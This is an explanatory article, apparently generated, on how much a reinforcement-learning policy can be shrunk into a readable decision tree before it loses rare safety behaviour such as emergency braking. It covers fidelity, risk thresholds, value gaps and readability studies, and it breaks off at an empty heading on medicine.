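# How Small a Readable Policy Can Be Before It Loses Safety-Relevant Behavior

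## Policies, decision trees and rare hazards

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state of a system, such as a car, a robot or a power grid. The state is the set of measurements that describe the system at one moment, and an action is something the controller can do next. Many policies now come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts a neural network to increase the total reward. The finished network may control the system well, but a person can't see from its numbers why it chooses an action. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, which a person can read if the tree is small, so engineers copy networks into trees. A smaller tree can distinguish fewer situations, and rare emergencies are the easiest to lose because losing them hardly changes average performance.

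### A car that must sometimes brake

A car following another vehicle has a state of two numbers: the gap d to the vehicle ahead, from 0 to 100 m, and the closing speed v at which that gap shrinks, from 0 to 20 m/s. The car can cruise or brake. The time left before a collision is d/v, and the car should brake when this is three seconds or less, that is, when d ≤ 3v. It should start braking at 30 m if the closing speed is 10 m/s, and at 60 m if it is 20 m/s. Suppose a neural network has learned exactly this rule.

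The car earns a reward of 1 for every step it drives without a crash, and a full trip lasts 500 steps. The total reward from one trip (one "episode") is the return, so a trip without a crash has a return of 500. Often what matters is the reward still to come. For a policy π and a state s, the expected future reward is

V(s) = E[r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T], starting from state s at step t and following π,

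where r_t is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and E averages over whatever chance there is in the system. Halfway through a trip the network's policy has an expected future reward of 250. A policy that never brakes has the same 250 on an open road and roughly 0 when the car ahead has stopped. Researchers also compute this quantity for a single action: the reward to expect if the car takes action a now and goes back to following π afterwards. Many textbook definitions shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which the car example leaves out.

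The scene is similar to one that Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) use to explain risk in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In their scene, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7, and only braking is safe below a distance of 5 m. If the vehicle keeps its speed, it moves to position 5, where even braking ends in a collision within two steps. They call a state critical when some of its actions carry too much risk and others do not. The car in the example is therefore in a critical state whenever it can still avoid a crash, but only by braking.

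### From network to tree

A decision tree starts at a top node, the root. Each inner node holds a split, a test with two outcomes that lead to two further nodes. A node without a test is a leaf, and it holds an action. The depth of the tree is the number of tests on its longest path. Splits come in two types:

- axis-aligned, which compares one feature (one measurement) with a threshold: d ≤ 20;
- oblique, which compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold: d − 3v ≤ 0.

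The usual way to get such a tree from a network is distillation, in which a simpler model learns to reproduce the actions of a trained policy, called the teacher. Ringer and Tokic (2026) describe the basic version in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*. They run the teacher, record many states and the action it took in each, and fit a standard classification tree that predicts the action from the state.

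The trees could have up to 1,024 leaves, and how well they copied their teachers varied a good deal. On cart-pole, where a cart moves left and right to balance a pole, the teacher averaged a return of 500 and the tree 488. On a simulated two-legged walker, the teacher averaged 3,917 and the tree 1,815. On one version of a moon-landing task, the tree did better than its teacher, 233 against 149, possibly because the teacher had overfitted. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, uses the term "information loss" for the gap that can open between the trained policy and the one that finally runs.

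Return is one way to score a copy. Another is fidelity, the share of states in which the tree's action matches the teacher's. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) measures it on 20,000 state-action pairs held back from training:

fidelity = (number of held-back states where tree and teacher agree) / (number of held-back states).

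The trees in that study had about 1,800 leaves each at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20, so a decision tree is not necessarily small enough for a person to read in one sitting.

### What the scores miss

Now suppose the teacher drives the car on 2,000 trips and we log all 1,000,000 states. One emergency occurs halfway through a trip and lasts 10 steps. The teacher brakes during those steps and cruises in the other 999,990 states.

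Compare this with the smallest tree there is, a single leaf that says "cruise". It agrees with the teacher in 999,990 of 1,000,000 logged states, which is a fidelity of 99.999%. On 1,999 trips it earns the full 500. On the remaining trip it crashes halfway and forfeits the last 250, so its average return is

(1,999 × 500 + 250) / 2,000 = 499.875,

or 99.975% of the teacher's. The tree has lost the only safety behavior there was to lose. By return it is nonetheless a far closer copy than the cart-pole tree of Ringer and Tokic, which gave up 2.4%, about a hundred times as much.

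The braking region, where d ≤ 3v, fills 30% of a chart of all possible gaps and closing speeds. Its states make up 0.001% of the log because ordinary driving and a competent teacher keep the car out of them. Both scores weight a state by how often it occurs, and they reflect how bad a mistake there would be only through the one lost half-trip.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) makes a related point with an artificial task in which the policy that agrees more with the teacher is the worse one. The task runs for T steps. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the teacher in a share of states proportional to 1/T, but it collects no reward. A policy that always goes right collects T − α, with α between 0 and 1, which is nearly the maximum, even though its share of disagreements stays roughly constant as the task gets longer.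 In this task the low return shows which policy is bad, because every run passes through the place where the mistake matters. The car passes through such a place on one trip in 2,000, so neither agreement nor return reveals its failure.

These problems also arise outside distillation. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the difficulty of making self-driving cars safe to the rarity of dangerous events combined with the number of variables in a traffic scene, and notes the same problem in medical diagnosis and aerospace. A size limit makes the problem worse, as simple counting shows.

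### Why a size limit merges situations

Every state ends up in exactly one leaf, and each leaf gives one action. A tree with L leaves therefore divides the state space into L regions, R₁ to R_L, and is constant on each. Marton writes it as a sum,

t(x) = λ₁·1[x ∈ R₁] + … + λ_L·1[x ∈ R_L],

where λ is the output of a leaf and 1[…] equals 1 if the state x lies in that region and 0 otherwise. Whatever the tree does, it can treat at most L regions differently. If a task has more situations than leaves, some of them must share a leaf and get the same action. A tree of depth k has at most 2^k leaves, so depth 3 means at most 8 regions and at most 8 different actions.

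Many states can often share a leaf without harm. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, included a stock-keeping task with 100 possible actions. A depth-3 tree has at most 8 leaves, so it has to ignore at least 92 of those actions, yet the best one scored 1.00 on a scale where 0 is random behavior and 1 is the best policy of any size. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, show a tree whose 8 leaves cover all 625 states of a game in which a tiger chases an antelope, an average of about 78 states per leaf. The rules still read like a sensible hunting plan, in which the tiger waits when the antelope is against the wall and the tiger is well placed, and otherwise closes the distance.

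Harm can arise when two situations that need different actions share a leaf. If the car's emergency shares a leaf with the open road, that leaf must output either "cruise", which disagrees with the teacher in 10 logged states, or "brake", which disagrees in 999,990. A training method that minimizes disagreements will assign "cruise". In larger trees too, merging two situations that need different actions adds as many errors as the rarer one has logged states, so when there are too few leaves, the method gives up the situations that appear least in the log.

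*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports a possible case of this outside toy examples. By the overall measures, a compact tree controlled a power grid as well as a far larger random forest (a model made of many trees), but in one scenario it produced an overload spike above a loading ratio of 1.2. The paper suggests that the tree may be too coarse to distinguish states that differ only slightly. It recommends treating the tree as a candidate controller that still needs safeguards.

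### Whether a safe tree exists, whether training finds it, and whether anyone can tell

A small tree is sometimes unsafe because it is too small, but the training method may also have missed a safe tree of the same size. A tree that looks safe may still fail in a state that has not come up yet.

Whether a tree of a given size can keep the required behavior depends on the task and the kind of tree, not on the search method. In the car example, a tree with one leaf cannot both cruise and brake. Two leaves suffice if the tree can use the oblique split d − 3v ≤ 0, which is the teacher's rule. No finite tree with axis-aligned splits matches the slanted boundary exactly, but a two-leaf tree that brakes whenever d ≤ 60 would brake everywhere it should, along with many places where braking is unnecessary.

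If a small tree can't copy one particular teacher policy, that is only weak evidence that the task needs a larger tree. In *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) describe a maze in which a robot sometimes slips into a neighboring cell. The best policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average, and no tree of depth less than 4 can represent it. A slightly different policy takes 13.3 steps and fits into depth 2. In other tasks, they found optimal policies that fit into depth 2, while the equally good policy that a standard solver returned did not fit into depth 5.

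The maze's depth-2 tree is small because it steers the robot away from an awkward corner and acts badly if the robot ends up there. In the maze, this adds half a step on average. If the corner contained a cliff but the robot seldom slipped into that corner, the average would look much the same.

Determining for certain whether a suitable tree exists requires searching all the trees within the limit. In *In Search of Trees*, Demirović, Schilling and Lukina (2024) calculate that the number of trees with a fixed shape grows as Pⁿ·Aⁿ⁺¹, where n is the number of splits, P the number of possible tests and A the number of actions. If the car's tree could choose among 100 gap thresholds and 20 speed thresholds, three splits would allow about 28 million trees and seven splits about 9 × 10¹⁶. Their algorithm skips most candidates without running them, and it guarantees the best tree for the thresholds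 and starting states it is given. They also state that small trees cannot control every environment.

Much of the loss happens in training. Vos and Verwer compared depth-3 trees produced by an optimizer that searches directly for the tree with the highest return with depth-3 trees produced by VIPER, the distillation algorithm of Bastani and colleagues. Both methods had the same size limit, so any gap between the trees comes from the method.

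| Task | VIPER | Direct optimizer, up to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial two-feature task (XOR) | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 grid | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 0.80 | 0.43 |

The frozen lake task, in which an agent has to cross a grid without falling into holes, is the instructive one. The teacher often passes through the right-hand side of the grid, so VIPER used leaves to copy what it does there. The small tree hardly ever goes that way, and VIPER had no leaves remaining to keep the agent out of the holes on the left, where it does go. Xiong and colleagues call this an imitation gap: the best small policy may behave differently from the best policy overall, and copying the latter can then be counterproductive. Direct optimization has limits too. It lost badly on tic-tac-toe, the largest task, where two hours were too few, and it proved that it had found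 the best possible tree in only 7 of 13 tasks. In the other six, time ran out first, so these runs do not establish how good the best depth-3 tree is.

The remaining option is to check the tree by reading it. A reader can see at once that the one-leaf car's tree has no "brake" action, a flaw that did not show up in fidelity or return. This ease of checking is the best argument for small trees, but it weakens as they grow, since a tree can contain a braking leaf and still fail to reach it in time.

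König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, show that a policy can score well and still be unsafe. They picked six tree policies for cart-pole with near-maximal return and used a verifier, a program that computes which states a policy can reach, to check whether the pole could fall or the cart leave its track within 200 steps. The reward in this task fully covers the safety requirement, because a policy earns it only until the first failure. Even so, none of the six passed, and one was proved safe for only 27 steps. A failed check is weaker evidence than a passed one, because the verifier works with sets of states slightly larger than those the system can reach, and it ran out of memory on some policies. For two of the trees, however, they found actual runs that fail. One of these trees fails from 12 of every 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 runs would have had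 about a 1 in 8,300 chance of revealing a failure.

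## Stating which behavior must survive

Before shrinking a policy, an engineer has to specify the behavior that the smaller version must keep, as a set of states and the acceptable actions in each. For the car, the rule is to brake when the gap is at most three times the closing speed. Few systems have such a simple rule, so researchers have derived the states and actions from a model of the system, expected reward, how often a state occurs, or an expert's knowledge. These methods can select quite different states.

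### Risk computed from a model

Rieder and colleagues need two inputs: a safety requirement, such as "never collide", and a model that gives the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. The risk of an action is the lowest probability of a violation within h steps that any policy can still achieve after taking it:

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · risk(s′, h − 1), summed over all next states s′,

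where risk(s′, h − 1) is the probability of a violation from s′ if the system behaves as safely as possible from then on. A program computes these numbers backward. A state that already violates the requirement has risk 1, and any other state has risk 0 when no steps remain. Each additional step builds on the results for the step before.

Suppose the vehicle ahead may be about to stop. If the car cruises for one more step, there is a 30% chance that it ends up too close to avoid a collision and a 70% chance that the danger passes. The risk of cruising is then 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0 = 0.30. If the car brakes, the chance of ending up too close is 1%, so the risk is 0.01. The user chooses a threshold ε, here 0.05, and every state falls into one of four categories:

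- safe: risk(s, a, h) ≤ ε for every action a;
- critical: risk(s, a, h) ≤ ε for at least one action and > ε for at least one other;
- dangerous: risk(s, a, h) > ε for every action, but no violation has happened yet;
- unsafe: the state already violates the requirement.

The car is in a critical state. If braking had a risk of 0.08, the state would be dangerous. Critical and dangerous states together make up the hazardous states, where at least one available action carries too much risk.

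The actions the tree may take depend on the state's category. In a safe state, it may take any action, and in a critical state, any action with a risk of at most ε. In a dangerous state, no action meets the threshold, so the designer must choose a fallback. Rieder and colleagues allow only the action with the lowest risk, and mention a fixed response such as halting as an alternative. These requirements are easier for a small tree to meet than copying the teacher. If gentle and hard braking are both safe enough, for example, the tree can use one leaf for both.

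The threshold ε depends on the task. Rieder and colleagues set it to 0 for highway driving, but to 0.075 for a frozen lake where every move has a 5% chance of slipping in another direction. On one square of the lake, moving north was not allowed because the runs that ended in a hole had a combined probability of 0.08, which is above the threshold.

A threshold above zero limits the risk of each decision but not the total risk of a trip. For example, a shortcut might cause a crash 4% of the time and otherwise return the car to where it was. With ε = 0.05, the car may take the shortcut every time, but after 20 attempts the probability of a crash is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. A tree that always picks a permitted action can therefore be unsafe overall.

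The horizon h matters too. If a crash is unavoidable but 15 steps away, a calculation with h = 10 gives a risk of 0. All six cart-pole trees that König and colleagues could not prove safe for 200 steps passed a 10-step check.

Many systems have no reliable model. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) uses a risk estimated from data instead, and lists the estimation error among the reasons its controller can differ from an ideal safe one. This error could be large for rare emergencies. In the log of the car's 2,000 trips, the teacher braked in all ten emergency states, so the log contains no information about what cruising would have done there, and someone would have to try it in a simulator.

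### The value gap and why it can disagree with risk

If the teacher comes with an estimate of future reward, no model is necessary. Write Q(s, a) for the expected future reward when action a comes first and the teacher takes over afterwards. Bastani and colleagues define what this text calls the value gap:

gap(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum over all actions a.

One way to decide which states to emphasize when training a tree is to measure how much reward the worst action in each state would lose. In this usage, a state is critical if failing to take the teacher's action there loses all later reward, as when the pole falls in cart-pole.

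However, the amount of later reward depends on how much of the trip is left. Suppose that any crash in the critical state above happens almost immediately. With 250 steps left, braking has an expected reward of 0.99 × 250 = 247.5 and cruising has 0.70 × 250 = 175, so the gap is 0.29 × 250 = 72.5. With 10 steps left, the gap is only 2.9, although the passengers are in the same danger.

The table adds two more situations. In one, the car reaches its highway exit and would lose 80 points by missing it. In the other, the car is already in serious trouble whatever it does.

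| Situation | Risk of worst and best action | Category at ε = 0.05 | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, 250 steps left | 0.30 and 0.01 | critical | 72.5 |
| Same emergency, 10 steps left | 0.30 and 0.01 | critical | 2.9 |
| Highway exit | 0 and 0 | safe | 80 |
| Serious trouble, 250 steps left | 0.60 and 0.31 | dangerous | 72.5 |

An engineer who prioritized states with the largest gaps would protect the exit first and the late emergency last. *I Don't Think So* (2021) uses the exit as an example of an important state because driving past it means a long detour. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found a similar pattern in a Pac-Man game where the player had to eat food and avoid a ghost. The difference between the best and worst action was largest in the states right next to food.

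Adding a fixed 1,000-point crash penalty to the reward can help, because the gaps for the two emergencies would then be 362.5 and 292.9, close together and well above the gap for the exit. Discounting later rewards also narrows the difference, but much less. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the original gaps become 26.6 and 2.8. With either change, the list of protected states depends on how the reward's designer weighed crashes against detours.

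*Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by using the difference in safety rather than reward. It ranks each state by how much the choice of action changes the best achievable probability of staying safe. For both emergencies in the table, this difference is 0.99 − 0.70 = 0.29, regardless of the steps left. The ranking is useful when there is time to check only some states, but it again requires a model, and it also gives 0.29 to the car in serious trouble. The threshold is still needed to show whether any acceptable action remains.

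Other versions of the value gap compare the best action with something other than the worst. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, subtract the average value of all actions from the best action's value, while *I Don't Think So* subtracts the value of the second-best action. Both gaps can be small even when one action is dangerous. If the car had ten actions, nine as good as braking and one as bad as cruising, the best-minus-average gap would be 7.25 instead of 72.5, and the gap to the second best would be zero. A safety requirement should use the worst action because carelessly merging two leaves might make the policy choose it.

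All these gaps also depend on the teacher's own estimates. Huang and colleagues point out that a self-driving car may not have learned that stopping at a red light is critical. A list derived from its policy would then omit red lights.

### Frequency and expert lists

In *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes*, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015) define the importance of a state as the probability that a run visits it, given that the run reaches some target. They do not look at the consequences of individual actions. They repeat important states more often in the training data, so that the tree keeps the decisions made there. For a protocol with roughly 10¹³ states, a tree with 19 nodes came within 0.7% of the best achievable probability of reaching the target.

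Whether this protects emergencies depends on the target. If the target is "finish the trip", the car's emergency has an importance of 1 in 2,000, and a small tree can leave it out. Brázdil and colleagues prove that changing the decisions in states of sufficiently low importance hardly affects the probability of reaching the target, which is why the missing brake did not show up in average return. But in that protocol the target was the failure itself, two users gaining access to two resources at the same time. If we choose "crash" as the target and examine a policy that never brakes, the emergency has an importance of 1 because every crash passes through it. This requires a policy that fails, since a teacher that never crashes produces no crashes to examine.

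An expert can also write the list directly. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* trains the tree only on states where at least one line carries more than 85% of its rated load. The limit is deliberately a little below 90%, the approximate load at which the controller begins to intervene. Such a rule doesn't need a model or a value function, and an operator can dispute it in plain terms. But it can include harmless states and miss dangers that don't show up in line loading. According to the study, a different limit could also change the balance between early intervention and unnecessary switching.

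Experts may disagree about what belongs on the list, and omissions are hard to spot. Huang and colleagues showed 72 participants, across six conditions, the critical states of a policy for the video game Pong, sometimes with a deliberate error. Showing a wrong action in one state clearly lowered participants' trust in the policy, but leaving out a critical state did not, although there was weak evidence that the omission made them quicker to take control. Pong is a simple game and the groups were small, but the result is a reason not to rely on a reviewer to notice what an expert forgot.

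Much of this work had a purpose other than specifying safety requirements. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) selected important states for summaries that show people what an agent can do, and participants who saw these summaries judged the agents' abilities more accurately than those who saw baseline summaries. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) lists diversity and visit frequency among the other criteria for choosing such examples. A highway exit may show very well how a car drives, but that alone does not make it relevant to safety. For a safety requirement, the model-based categories are the better starting point where a model exists, and the expert's list can be added to cover dangers the model omits. Without a model, the value gap is a reasonable substitute, provided that the reward penalizes violations heavily and the teacher has experienced them.

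### Measuring what survived

Once the hazardous states are known, we can compute fidelity on them alone:

hazardous-state fidelity = (hazardous states where tree and teacher agree) / (hazardous states tested).

If all ten emergency states count as hazardous, the one-leaf car tree scores 0% on this measure, against 99.999% overall. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls for a similar measure for learned simulators. This measure, decision-conditional fidelity, depends on whether an error changes which actions are possible or which one looks best.

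Overall fidelity guarantees very little about safety, as a calculation in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* shows. Its decision trees control a team of drones and disagree with their teachers in 2.1% of states. A run lasts up to 200 steps, and in the worst case every disagreement causes a collision, so the upper bound on the difference in collision probability is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. This bound is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The trees had a collision probability of 0.3% and the limit was 1%, which leaves a margin of 0.7 percentage points. A bound within that margin would need fidelity of about 99.9965%.

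The same study found that only 7% of the disagreements occur in states where another drone is within two grid cells. Fidelity in those states still depends on how common they are. The disagreements there make up 0.07 × 2.1%, or about 0.15%, of all states. If drones are this close in 10% of states, fidelity there is about 98.5%. If they are this close in only 0.5% of states, it is about 71%. A study therefore has to report the number of hazardous states alongside the number of errors.

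Fidelity also treats every disagreement as a fault, even when the tree has chosen another acceptable action or a better one. The power-grid tree matched its teacher's preferred action in only 78.3% of the highly loaded test states. Yet it kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 episodes, while the teacher managed 37. A second measure is therefore necessary:

violation rate = (runs from hazardous states that break the safety requirement within h steps) / (runs started in hazardous states).

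It makes sense to report this separately for critical and dangerous states, since in dangerous states even the best policy will sometimes fail.

Both policies need this test, because the teacher may be unsafe too. Pranger and colleagues tested drone controllers designed specifically for safety, in a model with 25,517 states. At the two highest levels of simulated wind disturbance, the controllers behaved unsafely in 15 and 775 states where safe behavior was possible. They also compared two neural networks on a smaller task, crossing a slippery grid without touching lava. The network that always started training from the same place was unsafe in part of the grid, while the one that started from random places behaved safely wherever that was possible.

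A tree that copied the first of these networks perfectly would score 100% on hazardous-state fidelity and still walk into the lava. If a teacher has a violation rate of 4% and its tree has a rate of 5%, copying the teacher more closely should remove about one percentage point. Removing the other four requires a better teacher, or a tree that departs from the teacher where the teacher acts unsafely.

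## Measuring how readable a tree is

After listing the hazardous states, an engineer has to decide how large the tree may be, which depends on who will read it and why. An operator who wants to know why the car just braked follows one path from the root to a leaf. A safety reviewer who has to approve the car must read every path, including those the car may never take, so a size limit that suits the operator can be far too high for the reviewer.

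### What to count

Researchers use several measures of size:

- the number of leaves, where a tree with L leaves has L − 1 tests;
- the depth;
- the average path length, Σ pₗ · dₗ, where dₗ is the number of tests on the way to leaf l and pₗ is the share of states that end there;
- the number of nonzero coefficients, which is one for the test d ≤ 20 and two for d − 3v ≤ 0;
- the length in bytes of the tree written out as a program.

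Leaf count is a common measure of readability. Ringer and Tokic use it because it does not depend on how a programmer writes the tree down, but it also does not reflect how complicated each test is. The tree-learning method in *Literati* (2026) allows tests more complex than a single threshold. On one dataset, a tree with 20 leaves matched the training accuracy of an ordinary tree with 40, but each test in the smaller tree may take longer to understand.

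Average path length can be low even when the rule a safety reviewer cares about is long. Suppose the car's tree sends 999,990 of the million logged states to "cruise" after one test, and the ten emergency states to "brake" after 12. The average is 0.99999 × 1 + 0.00001 × 12 = 1.00011 tests, but anyone checking the braking rule has to follow 12. *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) proposes a similar sum in which the user chooses the weights and can base them on importance instead of frequency. If the "cruise" and "brake" leaves each get a weight of one half, the result is 6.5, and shortening the braking rule would lower the result noticeably.

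### One decision or the whole tree

The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton distinguished two senses in which a person can "simulate" a model, and Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, build on the distinction. In the first sense, the person can work out by hand which action the model gives in one state. In the second, the person can read through the entire model. Trees of similar depth can differ enormously in the second sense:

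| Tree | Leaves | Most tests for one decision | Tests in the whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, where every test has a leaf on one side | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Full tree of depth 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 1,023 |
| Drone controller, depth 15 | about 1,800 | 15 | about 1,800 |
| Drone controller, depth 20 | about 4,200 | 20 | about 4,200 |

An operator could work out any single decision of the larger drone controller in 20 steps, but a reviewer reading the whole controller would have to go through about 4,200 tests and remember how they fit together. According to Kohler and colleagues, Lipton argues that a compact neural network can be easier to read in full than a very deep tree.

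Splitting a policy into several trees has a similar effect. *Active Feature Acquisition for Cost-Efficient Temporal Prediction with Reduced Participant Burden* (2026) presents a neural policy that chooses which measurements to collect from study participants, and distills it into one shallow tree per measurement period. An expert can carry out each decision by hand from a single tree, but someone approving the study protocol has to read all the trees.

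### Computing time and program length as stand-ins

Testing human readers is slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues used measurements that a computer can make. They used the time a computer needs to work out one action as a proxy for the first ability, and the size of the program in bytes as a proxy for the second. They distilled about 40,000 policies from neural networks: 35,000 for classic control tasks such as cart-pole, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari video games. Some were linear formulas or small neural networks, and the rest were axis-aligned or oblique trees with settings from 4 to 128 nodes.

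Software libraries usually hide a policy's arithmetic behind a single command, so a huge policy can look as short as a tiny one. Kohler and colleagues therefore translated every policy into a plain Python program that writes out each operation and runs them one after another. For example, in a task where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, the linear policy becomes three weighted sums of position and speed, one per action, and a few comparisons to find the largest. Before translation, policies of the same kind got nearly the same scores whatever their size. Afterward, trees scored better than neural networks on computing time, but a network could score better than a tree with a similar number of parameters on program length.

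Kohler and colleagues then examined whether readable policies earn less reward. For each task, they ran the best policy of each kind for 100 new episodes. In a moon-landing task, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward, and a small neural network offered the best compromise between readability and reward. In Pong, a tree offered the best compromise, and only policies above a certain level of readability solved the game. The researchers suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalize.

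On the harder tasks, the robots and the Atari games, the distilled policies performed worse than their teachers on average, and none solved Seaquest, a submarine game whose state has 180 numbers. Kohler and colleagues also trained a model to predict from each task's properties how readable its good policies were. The number of measurements in the state was the most useful predictor, accounting for 81% of the total importance for predicting computing time and 36% for predicting program length.

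So making a tree more readable doesn't lower its reward by a fixed amount. Its effect on safety has to be assessed separately, because 100 episodes seldom include a rare emergency. If the car's emergency occurs on one trip in 2,000, 100 trips have only about a 5% chance of including it.

Kohler and colleagues also measured how long a verifier takes to check, for example, whether a moon lander close to the ground could ever push itself downward. They generated 500 random questions of this kind per task and timed those where the answer was no. Verification time fell exponentially as the policies became more readable by either measure. They ran this test only on neural networks, because trees need different software whose times would not be comparable, so the result does not show how much faster a verifier would be on a tree with 10 leaves than on one with 1,000.

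The stand-ins agree with older user studies in which people found trees easier to understand than formulas or neural networks, but Kohler and colleagues did not test them on readers. The stand-ins could mislead because a computer multiplies a speed by 30.83 about as easily as it compares the speed with a threshold, while most people find the multiplication harder. They could also mislead because renaming a variable from "s[0]" to "gap_to_vehicle_ahead" makes a program longer but easier to read.

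### What people managed in tests

Piltaver and colleagues recruited 69 data-mining experts, students and other IT specialists to test how readable trees are, and 52 of them answered all 98 questions. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds, and had 3 to 11 leaves and depths of 2 to 7.

| Task | Correct answers | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify one animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
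| Explain which features would have to change for a different result | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Find the unusual property within a class | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

The last task most resembles a safety review. Most birds are in one leaf and the few flightless ones in another, and the respondent has to find the exception. More than a quarter of the answers were wrong, although no tree had more than 11 leaves. Experts got 89% right and students 64%, so a study that tests only students may underestimate professional reviewers.

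The results also fit the distinction between one decision and the whole tree. When people answered questions, the number of tests they had to follow affected their speed more than any other property of the tree. In the classification task, they took significantly longer to follow the longer path in 13 of 18 comparisons. When people rated the difficulty of entire trees, their ratings correlated much more strongly with the number of leaves (0.97) than with depth (0.57). These correlations come from only 11 trees, and Piltaver and colleagues caution against applying the results to large trees.

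Huysmans and colleagues tested business students on several formats in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), and decision tables did best. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues report in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (2014) that the students answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently when the models were larger. But the experiment is poor support for any particular size limit, because its main aim was to compare formats and the students had never used any of them before.

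Studies of control policies have mostly compared formats or tested a single tree. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), participants rated a tree and a list of rules as more usable than a neural network, and they answered a set of five prompts faster with them. The published statistics are consistent with 15 participants each trying all three. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate Pong policies from four methods. The researchers' own tree programs received the highest scores for interpretability and trust. These ratings were opinions, and a reader can trust a tree while misunderstanding it.

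Two recent studies do test understanding. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), 30 people with training in reinforcement learning saw a decision tree and states from the game Ms. Pac-Man, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. *ReShap* (2026) used the same task with 50 participants. Both studies recorded accuracy, response time and trust over four trials. Each used only one tree, so neither could find the size at which readers start to make mistakes. Neither had participants look for a fault in the whole policy.

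People without technical training may struggle with much smaller trees. *EUCA* (2021) showed such users a tree with two features and two layers. One thought it looked like a program, and another thought it would be hard to explain to family. Some wanted the display to highlight the path for their own case. Highlighting would help an operator understand one decision, but a reviewer would still have to read the other paths.

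### What the size measures leave out

A small tree can be unreadable if its features mean nothing to the reader. "Gap at most 20 m" is easier to understand than "feature 17 at most 0.31", though both count as one test. Piltaver and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3. Participants preferred 4 leaves to 10 by an average of 1.92 points and meaningful names to meaningless ones by 1.54, so losing the names hurt almost as much as adding six leaves. They preferred a drawn tree to one in plain text by 2.31 points, the largest difference, which matters when a tool delivers its policy as program code. Ringer and Tokic concede that a larger tree with clear features might be easier to read than a smaller one, and call for user studies to find out which measures match human understanding.

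The Pong policy that Kohler and colleagues presented in 2024 shows why variable names matter for safety too. One of its six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the height of the ball. The mistake did not affect the score in the normal game, where the two heights are 99.9% correlated, but it mattered in a modified game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Replacing the variable fixed the problem without retraining. Earlier research had exposed this flaw, so the example does not show that a reader would have found it unprompted. But nobody could have found it by reading if the variables had been called "feature 3" and "feature 5".

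Some researchers have proposed using language models to judge readability, for example by asking a model to explain a policy and measuring how predictable the explanation is. Kohler and colleagues warned in 2024 that a model may explain a game from prior knowledge of the game, and left the reliability of such explanations for later work. In Pong, for example, a model could easily describe a paddle that follows the ball when the tree actually makes it follow the opponent. Stronger models do not solve the problem, since a model that can process a tree with 4,000 leaves is a poor guide to what a person can read. Researchers would need to check a model's ratings against the answers of human readers.

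### Setting a limit

Limiting a tree's depth makes sense if people only need to follow single decisions. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) cites five to nine conditions as a suggested limit of human understanding, based on work by Feldman (2000). This limit applies to one explanation, so a tree of depth 9 satisfies it even with 512 leaves.

If someone has to approve the whole policy by reading it, the engineer should limit the number of leaves and, if the splits are oblique, the tests within them. Trees have been tested only up to 11 leaves, and those trees were about animals with mostly yes-or-no features. People classified single cases reliably with them but often missed exceptions. There is no comparable figure for control policies with numerical thresholds, so about ten leaves is a reasonable starting point but not an established safe size.

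The engineer can test a candidate limit on the people who will do the reviewing, for example by changing "brake" to "cruise" in a single leaf, or deleting an emergency branch, and seeing whether they notice. This can quickly expose an unreadable tree, but showing that a tree is readable enough takes many readers. If 20 reviewers each examine a faulty tree independently and all find the fault, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 successes in a row.

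## Very small trees in medicine

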